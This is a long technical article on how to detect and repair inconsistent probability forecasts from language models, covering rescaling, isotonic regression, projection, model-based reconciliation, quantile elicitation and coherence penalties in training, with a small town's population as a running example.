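If exactly one of several outcomes must be true, their probabilities should add up to 100%. When they don't, the simplest repair is to divide each one by the total. Suppose a forecaster gives a town a 60% chance of having fewer than 1,000 residents, 30% of having 1,000 to 99,999, and 35% of having 100,000 or more. The total is 125%, and dividing each answer by 1.25 gives 48%, 24% and 28%.

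The user could instead subtract the same amount from each answer. The excess is 25 points, so each answer loses 8.3, leaving 51.7%, 21.7% and 26.7%. Pettigrew (2017), in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, shows that both repairs give the nearest coherent set, but under different measures of distance. Equal shifts minimise the sum of the squared changes, which corresponds to the Brier score. Rescaling minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which depends on the ratios between the old and new probabilities. In Pettigrew's example, an expert gives a 50% chance that the next flu pandemic will come in 2019 and a 10% chance that it will not. Adding 20 points to each gives 70% and 30%, while rescaling keeps the ratio of five to one and gives 83% and 17%.

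Subtracting the same amount from each forecast and dividing each by the total can give very different results when the total is far from 100%. In *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent*, Kotawala (2026) sent each outcome of a partition to a different model as a separate question. One partition was about which sector would produce the largest stock-market launch by a US AI start-up in 2026. The four models gave their sectors 39%, 73%, 67% and 71%, a total of 250%. Subtracting 37.5 points from each reduces the first answer to 1.5%, but dividing each by 2.5 reduces it to 15.6%. The four forecasts alone are not enough to determine which result is more accurate.

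Equal shifts can also spoil a good estimate for an unlikely event. If a forecaster gives 55% to fewer than 1,000 residents, 30% to the middle range and 0.01% to 100,000 or more, the total is about 15 points too low. Adding five points to each raises the last estimate from 0.01% to about 5%, while rescaling leaves it at about 0.01%. When the total is too high, subtracting equally can push a small probability below zero. The nearest valid forecast then gives that event exactly 0%, which is too low for anything that could happen. Rescaling is therefore safer for population ranges, though it would not have corrected the forecast that began with 35% for 100,000.

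### Putting a threshold ladder in order

On a threshold ladder, the probability must never rise as the threshold rises. Isotonic regression finds the correctly ordered set of answers with the smallest sum of squared changes from the originals. A simple procedure for this moves up the ladder and averages neighbours that are in the wrong order. If the new average is out of order with the answer before or after it, the procedure adds that answer to the group and averages the whole group again.

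| Threshold | Original answers | After the first average | After the second average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 30% | 32% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 34% | 32% | 35% |
| 100,000 | 41% | 41% | 35% |

Here, 34% for 10,000 residents is higher than 30% for 1,000, so the procedure replaces both with their average, 32%. The 41% for 100,000 is also higher than 32%, so the procedure replaces all three original answers with their average, 35%.

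The repaired ladder is coherent, but it gives the same probability to a town of 1,000 and a city of 100,000. The repair replaced an obvious contradiction with the kind of tie Scott Alexander noticed. *Predicting accurate probabilities with a ranking loss* (2012) points out that isotonic regression can introduce ties when used to calibrate a model's scores, and suggests breaking them with the original scores. That would not work on this ladder because the original answers were in the wrong order. A user could make the probabilities fall slightly at each rung, but the rules of probability don't determine how large the steps should be.

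### Projecting several answers at once

Projection can handle many kinds of relation together. The user lists every rule that connects the questions, and a computer searches for the probabilities *q* that satisfy all of them while minimising

$$\sum_i (q_i-p_i)^2,$$

where *p<sub>i</sub>* is the original answer to question *i*. Equal shifts and isotonic regression are special cases for a partition and a ladder. *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability* credits Osherson and Vardi with proposing this method, called the coherent approximation principle, for combining the forecasts of a panel of judges.

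Two equal answers are coherent on their own, so projection leaves 35% for 1,000 residents and 35% for 100,000 unchanged. Adding the earlier answer of 30% for the range between them creates a 30-point gap, because the first answer should equal the sum of the other two. Projection makes the smallest total squared change, so it splits the gap equally, raising the first answer by 10 points and lowering the other two by 10 points each.

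| Residents | Original answer | After projection | Illustrative distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1,000 | 35% | 45% | 36% |
| 1,000 to 99,999 | 30% | 20% | 36% |
| At least 100,000 | 35% | 25% | 0.00003% |

The new answers are coherent, because 20% and 25% add up to 45%, but they still give 25% to a city of 100,000. Two of the three answers are also now further from the last column, which comes from the earlier bell curve with a median of 700 residents. The total error still falls, as the theorem guarantees, because the answer for 100,000 was so far off that moving it 10 points reduces the error by more than the other two changes increase it.

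Even a user who knew which answer was wrong could not get a good forecast from these numbers. Discarding the 35% for 100,000 and subtracting the middle range's probability from the first answer would leave 5%, which is still far too high for so unlikely an event. The other two answers are each only slightly wrong, but the difference between them is much too large.

*Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability* explains that projection gives the most likely coherent forecasts if each answer is a coherent forecast plus random noise, with the same amount of noise in every answer. That assumption may be reasonable when a model's answers vary from run to run, but it doesn't fit a model that ignores the threshold well, because that model's error is systematic and grows with the size of the town.

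### Projection on the forecasts of 2026 models

Kotawala also tested projection on real forecasts from Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.4-nano and an older Llama model, each of which answered every question eight times. On the negation, paraphrase, "and" and "or" groups from Paleka and colleagues' test, projecting the averaged answers improved the mean Brier score by 5.5%, from 0.220 to 0.208. The calculation takes about a millisecond for a partition and needs no further model calls.

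Nearly all of the gain came from the most incoherent quarter of the question groups, and Kotawala found no detectable gain in the others. This fits the theorem, which guarantees very little for small corrections. The groups from the prediction market Polymarket, each with up to eight outcomes, improved much more. Their mean Brier score fell from 0.220 to 0.174, about a fifth.

Correcting calibration helped more than projection did on the first set. The correction, Platt scaling, stretches or compresses all of a model's probabilities by an amount learned from past outcomes. It reduced the Brier score by 15.9%, and adding projection raised the reduction only to 17.4%. Making the forecasts coherent evidently left much of the models' error uncorrected.

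Projection can also make forecasts less accurate if the questions are not related in the way the user assumes. In an experiment where different models answered the questions in each group, it raised the Brier score on "or" questions by about 0.003, an increase small enough that it could be chance. Kotawala attributes it to a few recorded outcomes that broke the expected relation. For example, the outcome recorded for "at least one of these events happened" might not match the outcomes recorded for the events themselves. Kotawala's method also needs someone to specify how the questions are related.

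### Correcting one forecast with related questions

Paleka and colleagues built a program called ArbitrageForecaster around GPT-4o mini. It starts with a single question and generates the related ones itself. Its forecast is the coherent probability that the arbitrage calculation gives for the original question.

For a paraphrase, the corrected forecast is the average of the two answers in log-odds. For a negation, the program first subtracts the negation's probability from 100%, then averages in the same way. Suppose the model gives a 35% chance of at least 100,000 residents and a 50% chance of fewer than 100,000. The second answer implies a 50% chance of at least 100,000. The odds are 0.54 to 1 and 1 to 1, and averaging their logarithms gives odds of 0.73 to 1, or a probability of 42%. The correction makes an already bad forecast worse because the second answer was even further from the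 truth than the first.

The program can apply several checks in sequence. After each one, it gives the current forecast more weight, since that forecast now includes information from several answers. Otherwise, the later checks would have too much influence.

One round of correction does not make the program's own forecasts consistent. Paleka and colleagues imagine a model that gives 50% to a question, 60% to a paraphrase of it, and 70% to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. The program would correct the first answer to about 55% by comparing it with the second, and the second to about 65% by comparing it with the third. The program can reduce the remaining gap by running on its own output, so that it corrects each related answer before using it. Paleka and colleagues prove that if the forecasts converge as the number of rounds grows, to a value other than 0% or 100%, the inconsistency on that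 check disappears. The proof requires the program to generate the same related questions each time.

One round with all ten checks takes 49 model calls per question and costs about two cents with GPT-4o mini. Each further round multiplies the number of calls by 49, so four rounds would take almost six million calls and cost about $2,500 per question. Paleka and colleagues therefore tried only a few combinations of checks. The table shows how often the forecasts failed each check on news questions, before correction and after four rounds. For expected evidence, the program made four corrections in sequence, each with a new related question, instead of running on its own output.

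| Check | Original | Negation | Paraphrase | Negation and paraphrase | Expected evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 43% | 9% | 44% | 6% | 53% |
| Paraphrase | 27% | 17% | 3% | 2% | 18% |
| Expected evidence | 27% | 25% | 28% | 21% | 20% |
| Consequence | 10% | 3% | 2% | 0% | 6% |
| And | 20% | 65% | 12% | 39% | 5% |
| Or | 13% | 4% | 9% | 2% | 9% |
| And-or | 38% | 66% | 39% | 47% | 35% |
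| But | 75% | 91% | 79% | 97% | 68% |
| Conditional | 88% | 96% | 95% | 98% | 87% |
| Double conditional | 85% | 93% | 84% | 94% | 74% |
| Brier score | 0.185 | 0.201 | 0.175 | 0.202 | 0.173 |

The gains did not reliably carry over to other checks. Correcting for negation reduced failures on the negation check from 43% to 9% but more than tripled failures on the "and" check. For thresholds, all four versions made fewer errors on the consequence check, which tests the order of nested events, but three made more errors on the "but" check, which includes the interval question.

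Accuracy improved in two versions and worsened in two. The paraphrase version may have improved simply because it averages answers to several wordings, which reduces random variation. The expected-evidence version had the best Brier score and the lowest average inconsistency over all ten checks. It may have benefited from considering other relevant events. Paleka and colleagues had hoped for this but did not regard the evidence as clear. They did not try correcting for the consequence or "but" checks, and a correction for consequence would have left two equal forecasts unchanged.

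### Using the reasoning behind the forecasts

When two forecasts conflict, the reasoning behind them may show which is better, for example if one session found a recent census and the other did not. Yuan and colleagues, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the investment firm Bridgewater's AIA Labs, built a system that uses that reasoning.

The system first has Claude Opus 4.7 write a cluster of questions around the original one. A cluster can contain the complement, at least two other outcomes that form a partition with the original, and a chain of nested events. For a question about 10,000 residents, the chain might include thresholds of 1,000 and 100,000. A second model call checks the relations. Yuan and colleagues reviewed 50 approved groups of each type by hand and found no errors, which suggests an error rate below about 6% for each type. The clusters averaged 7.2 questions.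 Almost all had a complement and a chain, but only 369 of the 1,587 clusters in the final test had an approved partition with three or more outcomes.

Next, their GPT-5.1 forecaster answers every question separately and gives its reasoning. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, then reads all the questions, probabilities and reasoning in the cluster and produces a new forecast for each question. The new forecasts are token readouts.

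Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned the Qwen model, meaning that they continued its training on this specific task. Training adjusted the model to reduce a loss with three parts:

$$L = 0.33\,L_{\text{accuracy}} + 0.34\,L_{\text{distance}} + 0.33\,L_{\text{consistency}}.$$

The accuracy part is the Brier score. It covers only the original questions, because the generated ones had no recorded outcomes. The distance part is the average squared difference between the new forecasts and GPT-5.1's forecasts, and it discourages large changes without good reason. The consistency part penalises broken rules. For complements and partitions, the penalty is the squared difference between the total and 1. For a chain of *k* events, ordered from the most demanding to the least, it is

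$$\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{r=1}^{k-1}\max(0,\;p_r-p_{r+1}),$$

which is the average amount by which neighbouring answers are in the wrong order. The training multiplies this chain penalty by five.

The questions came from ForecastBench, the benchmark on which the best AI models have roughly matched superforecasters. Training used questions published up to February 2026 whose outcomes were known before March. The final test used 243 questions from prediction markets and 1,344 from regularly updated datasets, such as economic statistics and share prices. All were published between 10 May and 5 July, after the Qwen model's release, so the model could not have learned the outcomes in its original training. The results give the two groups of test questions equal weight.

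| Measure | GPT-5.1 forecaster | After reconciliation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.1517 | 0.1375 | −9.3% |
| Complements, squared error | 0.0468 | 0.0052 | −88.9% |
| Partitions, squared error | 0.2237 | 0.0220 | −90.2% |
| Nested chains, average reversal | 0.0186 | 0.0032 | −82.5% |

These are averages over three training runs, which gave similar results. All four improvements are too large to be due to chance. The Brier score fell by 11.1% on market questions and 7.7% on dataset questions. It fell by 20% on the complements, whose outcomes follow from those of the original questions.

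### Where the improvement came from

Yuan and colleagues compared their system with simpler methods and with versions of it that lacked one component. Negative numbers are improvements over the original GPT-5.1 forecasts. The partition column includes complements.

| Method | Brier score | Partition errors | Reversals in chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Without the reasoning | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
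| Without the consistency penalty | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
| Ten runs of one question instead of related questions | −8.9% | −58% | −50% |
| GPT-5.1 in place of the fine-tuned model | −5.8% | −18% | −2% |
| Average of ten GPT-5.1 runs | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Projection | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to satisfy every rule | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

The reasoning accounts for most of the gain in accuracy. Without it, the fine-tuned model improved the Brier score by only 2.7%, about the same as projection, which also uses only the numbers. The model probably did not gain mainly by learning how ForecastBench questions tend to turn out, since the version without the reasoning was trained on the same questions and improved much less.

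Projection helped less here than in Kotawala's test. One likely reason is that Yuan and colleagues scored only the original question in each cluster, while the theorem guarantees an improvement for the whole cluster. The forecasters and questions also differed.

The related questions and the consistency penalty contributed much less to accuracy. Removing the penalty slightly improved the Brier score, and replacing the related questions with ten runs of the original question left the score almost as good. Neither difference from the full system is statistically significant. The related questions and the penalty did make the forecasts much more consistent, but the results do not show that this consistency made them more accurate. A trained model that reads several explanations of the same question seems to gain nearly as much accuracy.

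Averaging ten runs is a strong alternative for someone who cares only about accuracy. The full system's lead over it, 9.3% against 6.6%, could be due to chance (p = 0.21). Averaging also requires no training, but it uses somewhat more forecasting runs than a typical cluster and leaves more contradictions.

Asking a model to reconcile inconsistent forecasts can make them less accurate or less coherent. GPT-5.1 satisfied every rule when the prompt listed them, but when it didn't have the reasoning behind the forecasts, its revised answers were less accurate than the originals. In Kotawala's test of a similar repair, an LLM combined the forecasts for 100 partitions without an explicit list of rules. Average incoherence fell by 87%, but seven partitions became less coherent.

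### Why the ordering errors look small

The original GPT-5.1 forecasts had small errors on nested chains, with an average reversal of 1.9 percentage points, and large errors on partitions, where totals typically missed 100% by about 47 points. The 47-point figure is the square root of the squared error in the table, which puts it in the same unit as the reversal.

Part of the difference arises because the chain measure does not count ties as errors. A forecaster that ignores size and gives 35% to at least 1,000 residents, at least 10,000 and at least 100,000 has a chain error of zero. If it also gives 35% to each of the four ranges that these thresholds create, those probabilities total 140% instead of 100%, and the squared partition error is 0.16.

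The results for the two groups of questions confirm that forecasts can be less consistent by one measure but more consistent by another. Partition totals typically missed 100% by 57 points on dataset questions and 35 points on market questions, but reversals were slightly smaller on dataset questions, at 1.7 points compared with 2.0.

Large partition errors could also come from overestimating every unlikely outcome, so they do not prove that GPT-5.1 ignored scale. Squared errors do not show whether the totals were too high or too low. A more direct test would have been to measure how steeply the probabilities fell along each chain, but Yuan and colleagues did not report this.

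The repair also doesn't specifically correct ties. The chain penalty is zero for them, and the distance penalty discourages the model from moving the answers apart. The accuracy part of the loss could still teach the model to respond to thresholds, because some training questions had thresholds and known outcomes, but it is unclear whether it did. The repaired partitions also remained far from exact. Their squared error fell by 90%, which means that the typical gap fell by about 70%, from 47 points to 15.

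Yuan and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Their model is relatively small, and cost and running time prevented them from reconciling large numbers of forecasts at once. Someone must supply the relations between events, because the system cannot discover them from the data. It handles only complements, partitions and nested chains. They suggest adding "soft" constraints, which describe how forecasts should usually be related rather than how they must be. For a town of 400 people, a soft constraint could require a much lower probability for 100,000 residents than for 1,000, but someone would first have to use the growth of similar towns to estimate how much lower.

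## Can asking or training differently prevent the problem?

Asking related questions together prevents many contradictions, and asking for a single probability distribution rules out contradictions between thresholds. Either method can still produce a poor forecast for the city of 100,000. Training can also make a model more consistent, but the most direct tests so far used small models and simple facts, not forecasts.

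### Asking related questions together

In their main experiment, Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B each of the 14 questions about a stock's return in a separate session. When they put all 14 in a single request, in random order, incoherence fell almost to zero. The remaining incoherence was about as large as rounding to four decimal places would cause.

They also tried asking two questions at a time. Incoherence fell when they paired each event with its complement, but rose when they paired events that were not nested, most of which only partly overlapped. A second question therefore seems to help only when its answer follows directly from the answer to the first.

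Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, found a smaller effect of the same kind in newer models. The questions described a person and asked for the probabilities of two statements and of combinations of them, either in separate requests or all in one. Asking for them all in one request lowered the probability that both statements were true, relative to the probability of the less likely statement, by 2.3 to 3.4 percentage points in GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash. All of these reductions were below the five points that Jhang had set in advance as the smallest important difference.

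A user who wants forecasts for several town sizes could therefore list all the thresholds in one request. The model's probabilities would likely be in the right order, as they mostly were when Filbry and colleagues let models see their earlier answers. But the model could still start with a poor estimate and fit the others around it. Andrews and Sarkar's grouping experiments measured coherence, not accuracy, so they don't show that the forecasts improved.

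### Supplying figures and averaging runs

The information in the prompt also mattered when each question had its own session. Andrews and Sarkar tried four additions:

| Addition to the prompt | Effect on incoherence |
|---|---|
| How many of the last 60 returns fell in each range | Decrease |
| Instructions to count the returns in each range, start from those proportions and then apply judgment | Large increase |
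| The company's name | Small increase |
| The company's name and a recent headline | Large increase |

The first two additions point the model to the same figures, yet they had opposite effects. This may be because a model that has to count 60 numbers in every session can get different totals and then adjust them differently. When the prompt supplies the totals, every session starts from the same figures. Andrews and Sarkar did not test this explanation.

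Wang and colleagues found that search made all eight of their models more accurate, so the result for headlines is not a reason to withhold news from a forecaster. A forecast can become more accurate and less coherent at the same time. News gives a model more to interpret, and the model may interpret the same article differently from one question to the next.

Averaging a model's estimates over several runs never makes them more incoherent than the individual runs are on average. If one run gives an event and its complement 60% and 50%, and another gives them 40% and 50%, the averages are 50% and 50%, which are coherent. But averaging reduces random variation, not errors that recur in every run. Averaging five runs helped GPT-OSS-120B only a little, because 95% of its answers were identical in all five.

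### Asking for one distribution

Instead of asking about each threshold, a user can ask how large the town will be and request the answer as a distribution. One way is to ask for quantiles, which are the values that the quantity has a stated chance of not exceeding. For a town of 400 people, a model might answer:

| Chance that the population is no higher | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
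| Residents | 200 | 350 | 700 | 1,400 | 2,500 |

The user can then calculate the probability for any threshold in this range by drawing straight lines between the points. If a threshold *x* lies between the quantiles *q*<sub>1</sub> and *q*<sub>2</sub>, which have the probabilities τ<sub>1</sub> and τ<sub>2</sub>, then

$$P(N \le x) = \tau_1 + (\tau_2-\tau_1)\,\frac{x-q_1}{q_2-q_1}.$$

For 1,000 residents, this gives 50% plus 25% × 300/700, or 61%, so the chance of a larger population is 39%. The chance of more than 2,000 residents is 17%. The chance of a population between 1,000 and 2,000 is therefore the difference, 22%, and there is no need to ask the model for it separately.

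The five quantiles show only that the chance of 100,000 residents is at most 10%. *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (2025) uses the straight-line method to estimate the chance that a shop sells at least one unit of an item, and treats values above the highest quantile as impossible. That assumption would be wrong here because the model gave a 10% chance of more than 2,500 residents. A user could fit a lognormal curve to the quantiles, which would make a city of 100,000 extremely unlikely, but the shape of the upper end would then be the user's assumption, not the model's forecast. It is better to ask for the 99% and 99.9% quantiles as well.

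A model can also write quantiles in the wrong order, for example 900 residents at 50% and 800 at 75%. The statistical forecasting package *exdqlm* (2026) offers the two standard corrections. Sorting swaps the two numbers. Isotonic regression replaces both with their average, 850, which implies a 25% chance of exactly 850 residents. Either correction restores the order without adding any information about the town.

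One curve also covers only one date. *Foundation Model Forecasts* (2025) points out that separate distributions for several dates are not enough to calculate the chance that a quantity will ever pass a threshold. Suppose a town has a 30% chance of having more than 1,000 residents at the end of 2027 and a 30% chance at the end of 2028. The chance that it does so on at least one of those dates could be anything from 30%, if it always exceeds 1,000 on both dates or neither, to 60%, if it never does on both. Scott Alexander's questions about Próspera named different years, so a user would need two curves or, better, a set of simulations that track the town's population from year to year.

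### How good are the curves?

Bots have answered numeric questions since early 2025, submitting each forecast as a cumulative curve with 201 points, according to Metaculus' *Spring AI Forecasting Benchmark is Starting*. Since spring 2026, a bot can put at most 20% of the probability between two neighbouring points, down from 59%.

The table compares a team of the best bots with a team of professionals. A score of zero means equal accuracy, and a negative score means the professionals did better. When the answer to a yes-or-no question turns out to be "yes", the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability to the professionals'. A score of −10 then means the bots' probability was about a tenth lower.

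| Tournament | Yes-or-no | Multiple-choice | Numeric |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | −9.8 | −37.5 | −8.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −14.8 | −32.9 | −23.2 |
| Spring 2026 | −2.5 | −5.0 | +3.5 |

The numeric score for spring 2026 covers only 21 questions, and Metaculus advises against giving these comparisons much weight. But the results suggest that bots can now produce reasonable curves for questions about the next few months. They do not show that asking for a curve is better than asking about thresholds, because the bots improved on every type of question and the questions differed between types.

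Curves for longer periods can go badly wrong when a quantity has been growing fast. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, asked up to 30 models for the 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% quantiles of growing series. They scored the answers with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which adds up the Brier score over every possible threshold:

$$\text{CRPS} = \int \left(P(N \le z) - \mathbf{1}[z \ge y]\right)^2 dz.$$

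*y* is the actual value, and the term in brackets is 1 when the threshold *z* is at least as high as *y* and 0 otherwise. The CRPS is in effect the score for a threshold ladder that includes every possible threshold. Suppose a forecaster gives a 25% chance that a town's population exceeds each threshold from 10,000 to 100,000, and the town turns out to have 700 residents. Each of those thresholds has a squared error of 0.0625, and together they add 5,625 to the score. Being completely wrong about every threshold from 700 to 1,200 would add only 500. A single yes-or-no question about whether the town has more than 1,000 residents would not measure the error at thresholds above 10,000.

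Merrill and colleagues then compared the scores with a general index of each model's capability. In the table, a positive correlation means more capable models forecast better.

| Series | Correlation of capability with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Computer strategy game, shortest period | +0.67 |
| Computer strategy game, longest period | −0.42 |
| Measles cases in US states, 2 weeks ahead | +0.64 |
| Measles cases in US states, 20 weeks ahead | −0.41 |
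| Simulated epidemic that grows exponentially, then declines | −0.62 |
| Simulated series that grows in a straight line, then drops | +0.61 |
| US house prices from 2005, 36 months ahead | −0.67 |

The more capable models detected rapid growth and raised their 90% quantiles to follow it, but their 10% quantiles hardly changed. When the growth ended, the upper estimates were far too high. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned that a currency reform might end Brazil's hyperinflation but still extrapolated the trend. Its middle estimate was about seven million times too high.

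Scoring the forecasts at a single threshold hid the problem. On the four types of game question where declines were common, the correlation for the longest period was −0.50 when Merrill and colleagues scored the forecasts with the CRPS. It was +0.50 when they turned the same forecasts into yes-or-no forecasts and used the Brier score.

These correlations don't show that capable models are worse at numeric forecasts in general. The researchers chose the housing data because prices later collapsed, although the measles data covered every usable season from 1928 to 1962. The models often saw only unlabelled numbers, and naming the subject reversed the result for COVID-19 but made no difference for hyperinflation. The CRPS also gives great weight to a few very large misses, and newer models have since appeared. Still, users should carefully check the upper quantiles when forecasting something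 like the population of a small town that has tripled in size within a few years. A model's estimates could vary strongly with the threshold and be consistent with each other, yet still greatly overstate the probability that the town will grow to 100,000 people.

### Asking for several estimates

Asking for several estimates of one probability is different from asking for quantiles, because estimates for a threshold of 1,000 residents give no information about a threshold of 100,000. In Jhang's study, a model had to give five estimates of the same probability, each with a weight, and a program took the weighted average. For a statement about a man's job and hobby, for example, GPT-6.1 Sol gave estimates from 0.5% to 5%, which averaged 1.9%, close to the 2% it had given when asked directly.

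The method did not reliably improve judgment. Jhang tested it on problems where people often err, such as by ignoring base rates or responding to irrelevant numbers. Of 45 tests planned in advance, covering the five-estimate format and other effects, 11 found an effect in a clear direction. Only one effect was clearly larger than the minimum Jhang considered important, and it was harmful. When a prompt stated that an event had happened and then asked for its probability, GPT-OSS-120B's error was about 10 points larger with five estimates than with one. On the same task, Claude Sonnet 5.5's error was about four points smaller with five estimates.

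A follow-up experiment measured the effect of asking for weights separately from the effect of using them in the average. Asking for weights increased the error on base-rate problems by 2.75 points, while the weighted and simple averages of the same answers differed by only about 0.05 points. The request itself evidently changed the estimates, so a better way of averaging them would not have helped. None of these problems involved forecasts at different thresholds, but the mixed results are a reason to test the method on a given model before adopting it.

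### Training on one question at a time

The usual way to train an LLM forecaster is to reward accurate answers to individual questions. In *AlphaBet* (2026), for example, the reward is the negative Brier score plus a term for correct formatting. Neither term compares a forecast with the model's answer to a related question.

Even so, training a model on the outcomes of events can reduce contradictions. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained the small model Qwen3-8B this way to produce OpenForecaster-8B. On the consistency test by Paleka and colleagues, the average arbitrage score fell by 15% overall, but the results differed between checks.

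| Check | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| And | 0.016 | 0.004 |
| Consequence | 0.010 | 0.003 |
| Paraphrase | 0.030 | 0.020 |
| But | 0.040 | 0.027 |
| Negation | 0.043 | 0.063 |

The model made smaller errors on nested events, such as population thresholds, but larger errors on pairs of an event and its complement. The improvement on nested events does not show that the model responded more to size, because the consequence check does not penalise giving both events the same probability.

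Training on outcomes could teach a model about scale more directly than a consistency reward could. If a city of 100,000 never appears, an answer of 35% receives a much larger penalty than an answer near zero. This works only if the training includes thresholds far from the likely values, because closely spaced thresholds teach the model little about how quickly probabilities should fall.

Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, argues that the first stage of a model's training, predicting text, can itself cause contradictions. Suppose half the writers in the training data assert a claim and half deny it, and 60% of those who assert it write formally, compared with 40% of those who deny it. A model that predicts this text perfectly will give the claim a 60% chance after a formal prompt and 40% after an informal one. A bettor could buy a bet that pays $1 if the claim is true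 for 40 cents, sell it for 60 and keep 20 cents whether or not the claim is true. More data of the same kind would not change this, because training never compares the model's answers to the two prompts. The argument is correct for this simple case, but it doesn't show how much of the incoherence in real models comes from this effect.

### Rewarding coherence

In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) proposes using the guaranteed profit from the best Dutch book as a penalty during training. A program would invent a set of possible outcomes and build events from them, so it would know every logical relation between the events. The model would then state a probability for each event. Like other consistency checks, this doesn't require knowing what actually happened, so the questions could concern imaginary situations. The program could also describe the same event in different words and penalise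 any difference between the model's answers.

This is a proposal, and Andrews did not train a model with it. Andrews also stresses that a model could avoid the penalty with coherent answers that are useless as forecasts.

Dragonevskiy tested a narrower version on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from 2024. The experiment added two penalties to ordinary training on true and false statements. One penalty compared the probability of a statement with that of its negation. The other compared the model's answers to the same statement in two formats, one in Russian and one in English. The training statements included real facts, such as the capitals of countries, and claims about fictional things.

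The penalty removed nearly all the contradictions between statements and their negations, but two of the first four training runs failed in a different way. In some cases, the model gave every statement a probability of 50%, which satisfies both checks but doesn't indicate which statements are true. In others, it gave extreme probabilities that agreed with one another but no longer corresponded to whether the statements were true. In the failed runs, the model's accuracy on a test of simple reasoning fell to chance.

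Dragonevskiy's remedy was a further term based on the Brier score. With the weights used in the main experiment, the training minimised

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + 0.3 \times \text{profit} + 0.5\,(p-t)^2,$$

where *t* is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. The last term applies only to statements whose truth is known. An answer of 50% now costs 0.125 whether the statement is true or false, and a confident wrong answer costs up to 0.5, so neither way of avoiding the bettor is free any longer.

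The table compares ordinary training with two versions that use the new term, in each case as the bettor's profit on new statements.

| Training | Profit from negations (median) | Profit from different formats (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.282 | 0.116 |
| With the Brier term only | 0.118 | 0.137 |
| With the Brier term and the profit penalty | 0.0015 | 0.041 |

The Brier term alone accounted for part of the improvement on negations, but only the profit penalty improved agreement between the two formats. Accuracy on new facts was 84.8% with both terms and 83.2% after ordinary training. Eight of the ten runs met the stability standard that Dragonevskiy had set in advance. Phi-3.5, a model from a different family, showed similar gains.

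One of four runs with a larger, 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed, although four later runs with adjusted weights did not. Even before this training, nearly all of the larger model's answers were close to 0% or 100%, which can make a model look coherent without making it well calibrated. The statements came from fixed templates, and the experiments included no future events or threshold ladders. The experiments show that a coherence reward can work when training also rewards accuracy, but not that it would lower a forecast for a city of 100,000.

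### Using such a forecast today

Someone who needs a forecast now can do several things without training a model:

1. Use a current leading model with search. *AI forecasting in 2026* concludes that the choice of model mattered most in the early Metaculus tournaments. Once nearly everyone used a leading model, the software around it also made a difference, worth about nine months of progress in the underlying models.
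2. Put the current value, its date and past growth rates in the prompt. If frequencies matter, calculate them first and give the model the totals.
3. Ask for the quantity on a fixed date, with quantiles from 1% to 99.9%. Check that they are in order, then calculate every threshold and range from the same curve.
4. Compare the highest quantiles with how often similar places have grown that fast for that long. This matters most for long periods and for quantities that have recently grown quickly.
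5. In a separate session, ask about the most important threshold directly. If the curve implies 0.4% and the direct answer is 35%, do not simply average them. Read the reasoning and see which answer started from the current population and the growth required.
6. Repeat both questions a few times to see how much the answers vary. Close agreement between runs shows that the answer is stable, but it may still be wrong.
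7. If the forecasts cover several related events, ask for them together or give a model all the forecasts and the reasoning behind them, as Yuan and colleagues did. They had trained their model for this task, and an untrained one may do worse, so keep the original forecasts and score both versions when the outcomes are known.
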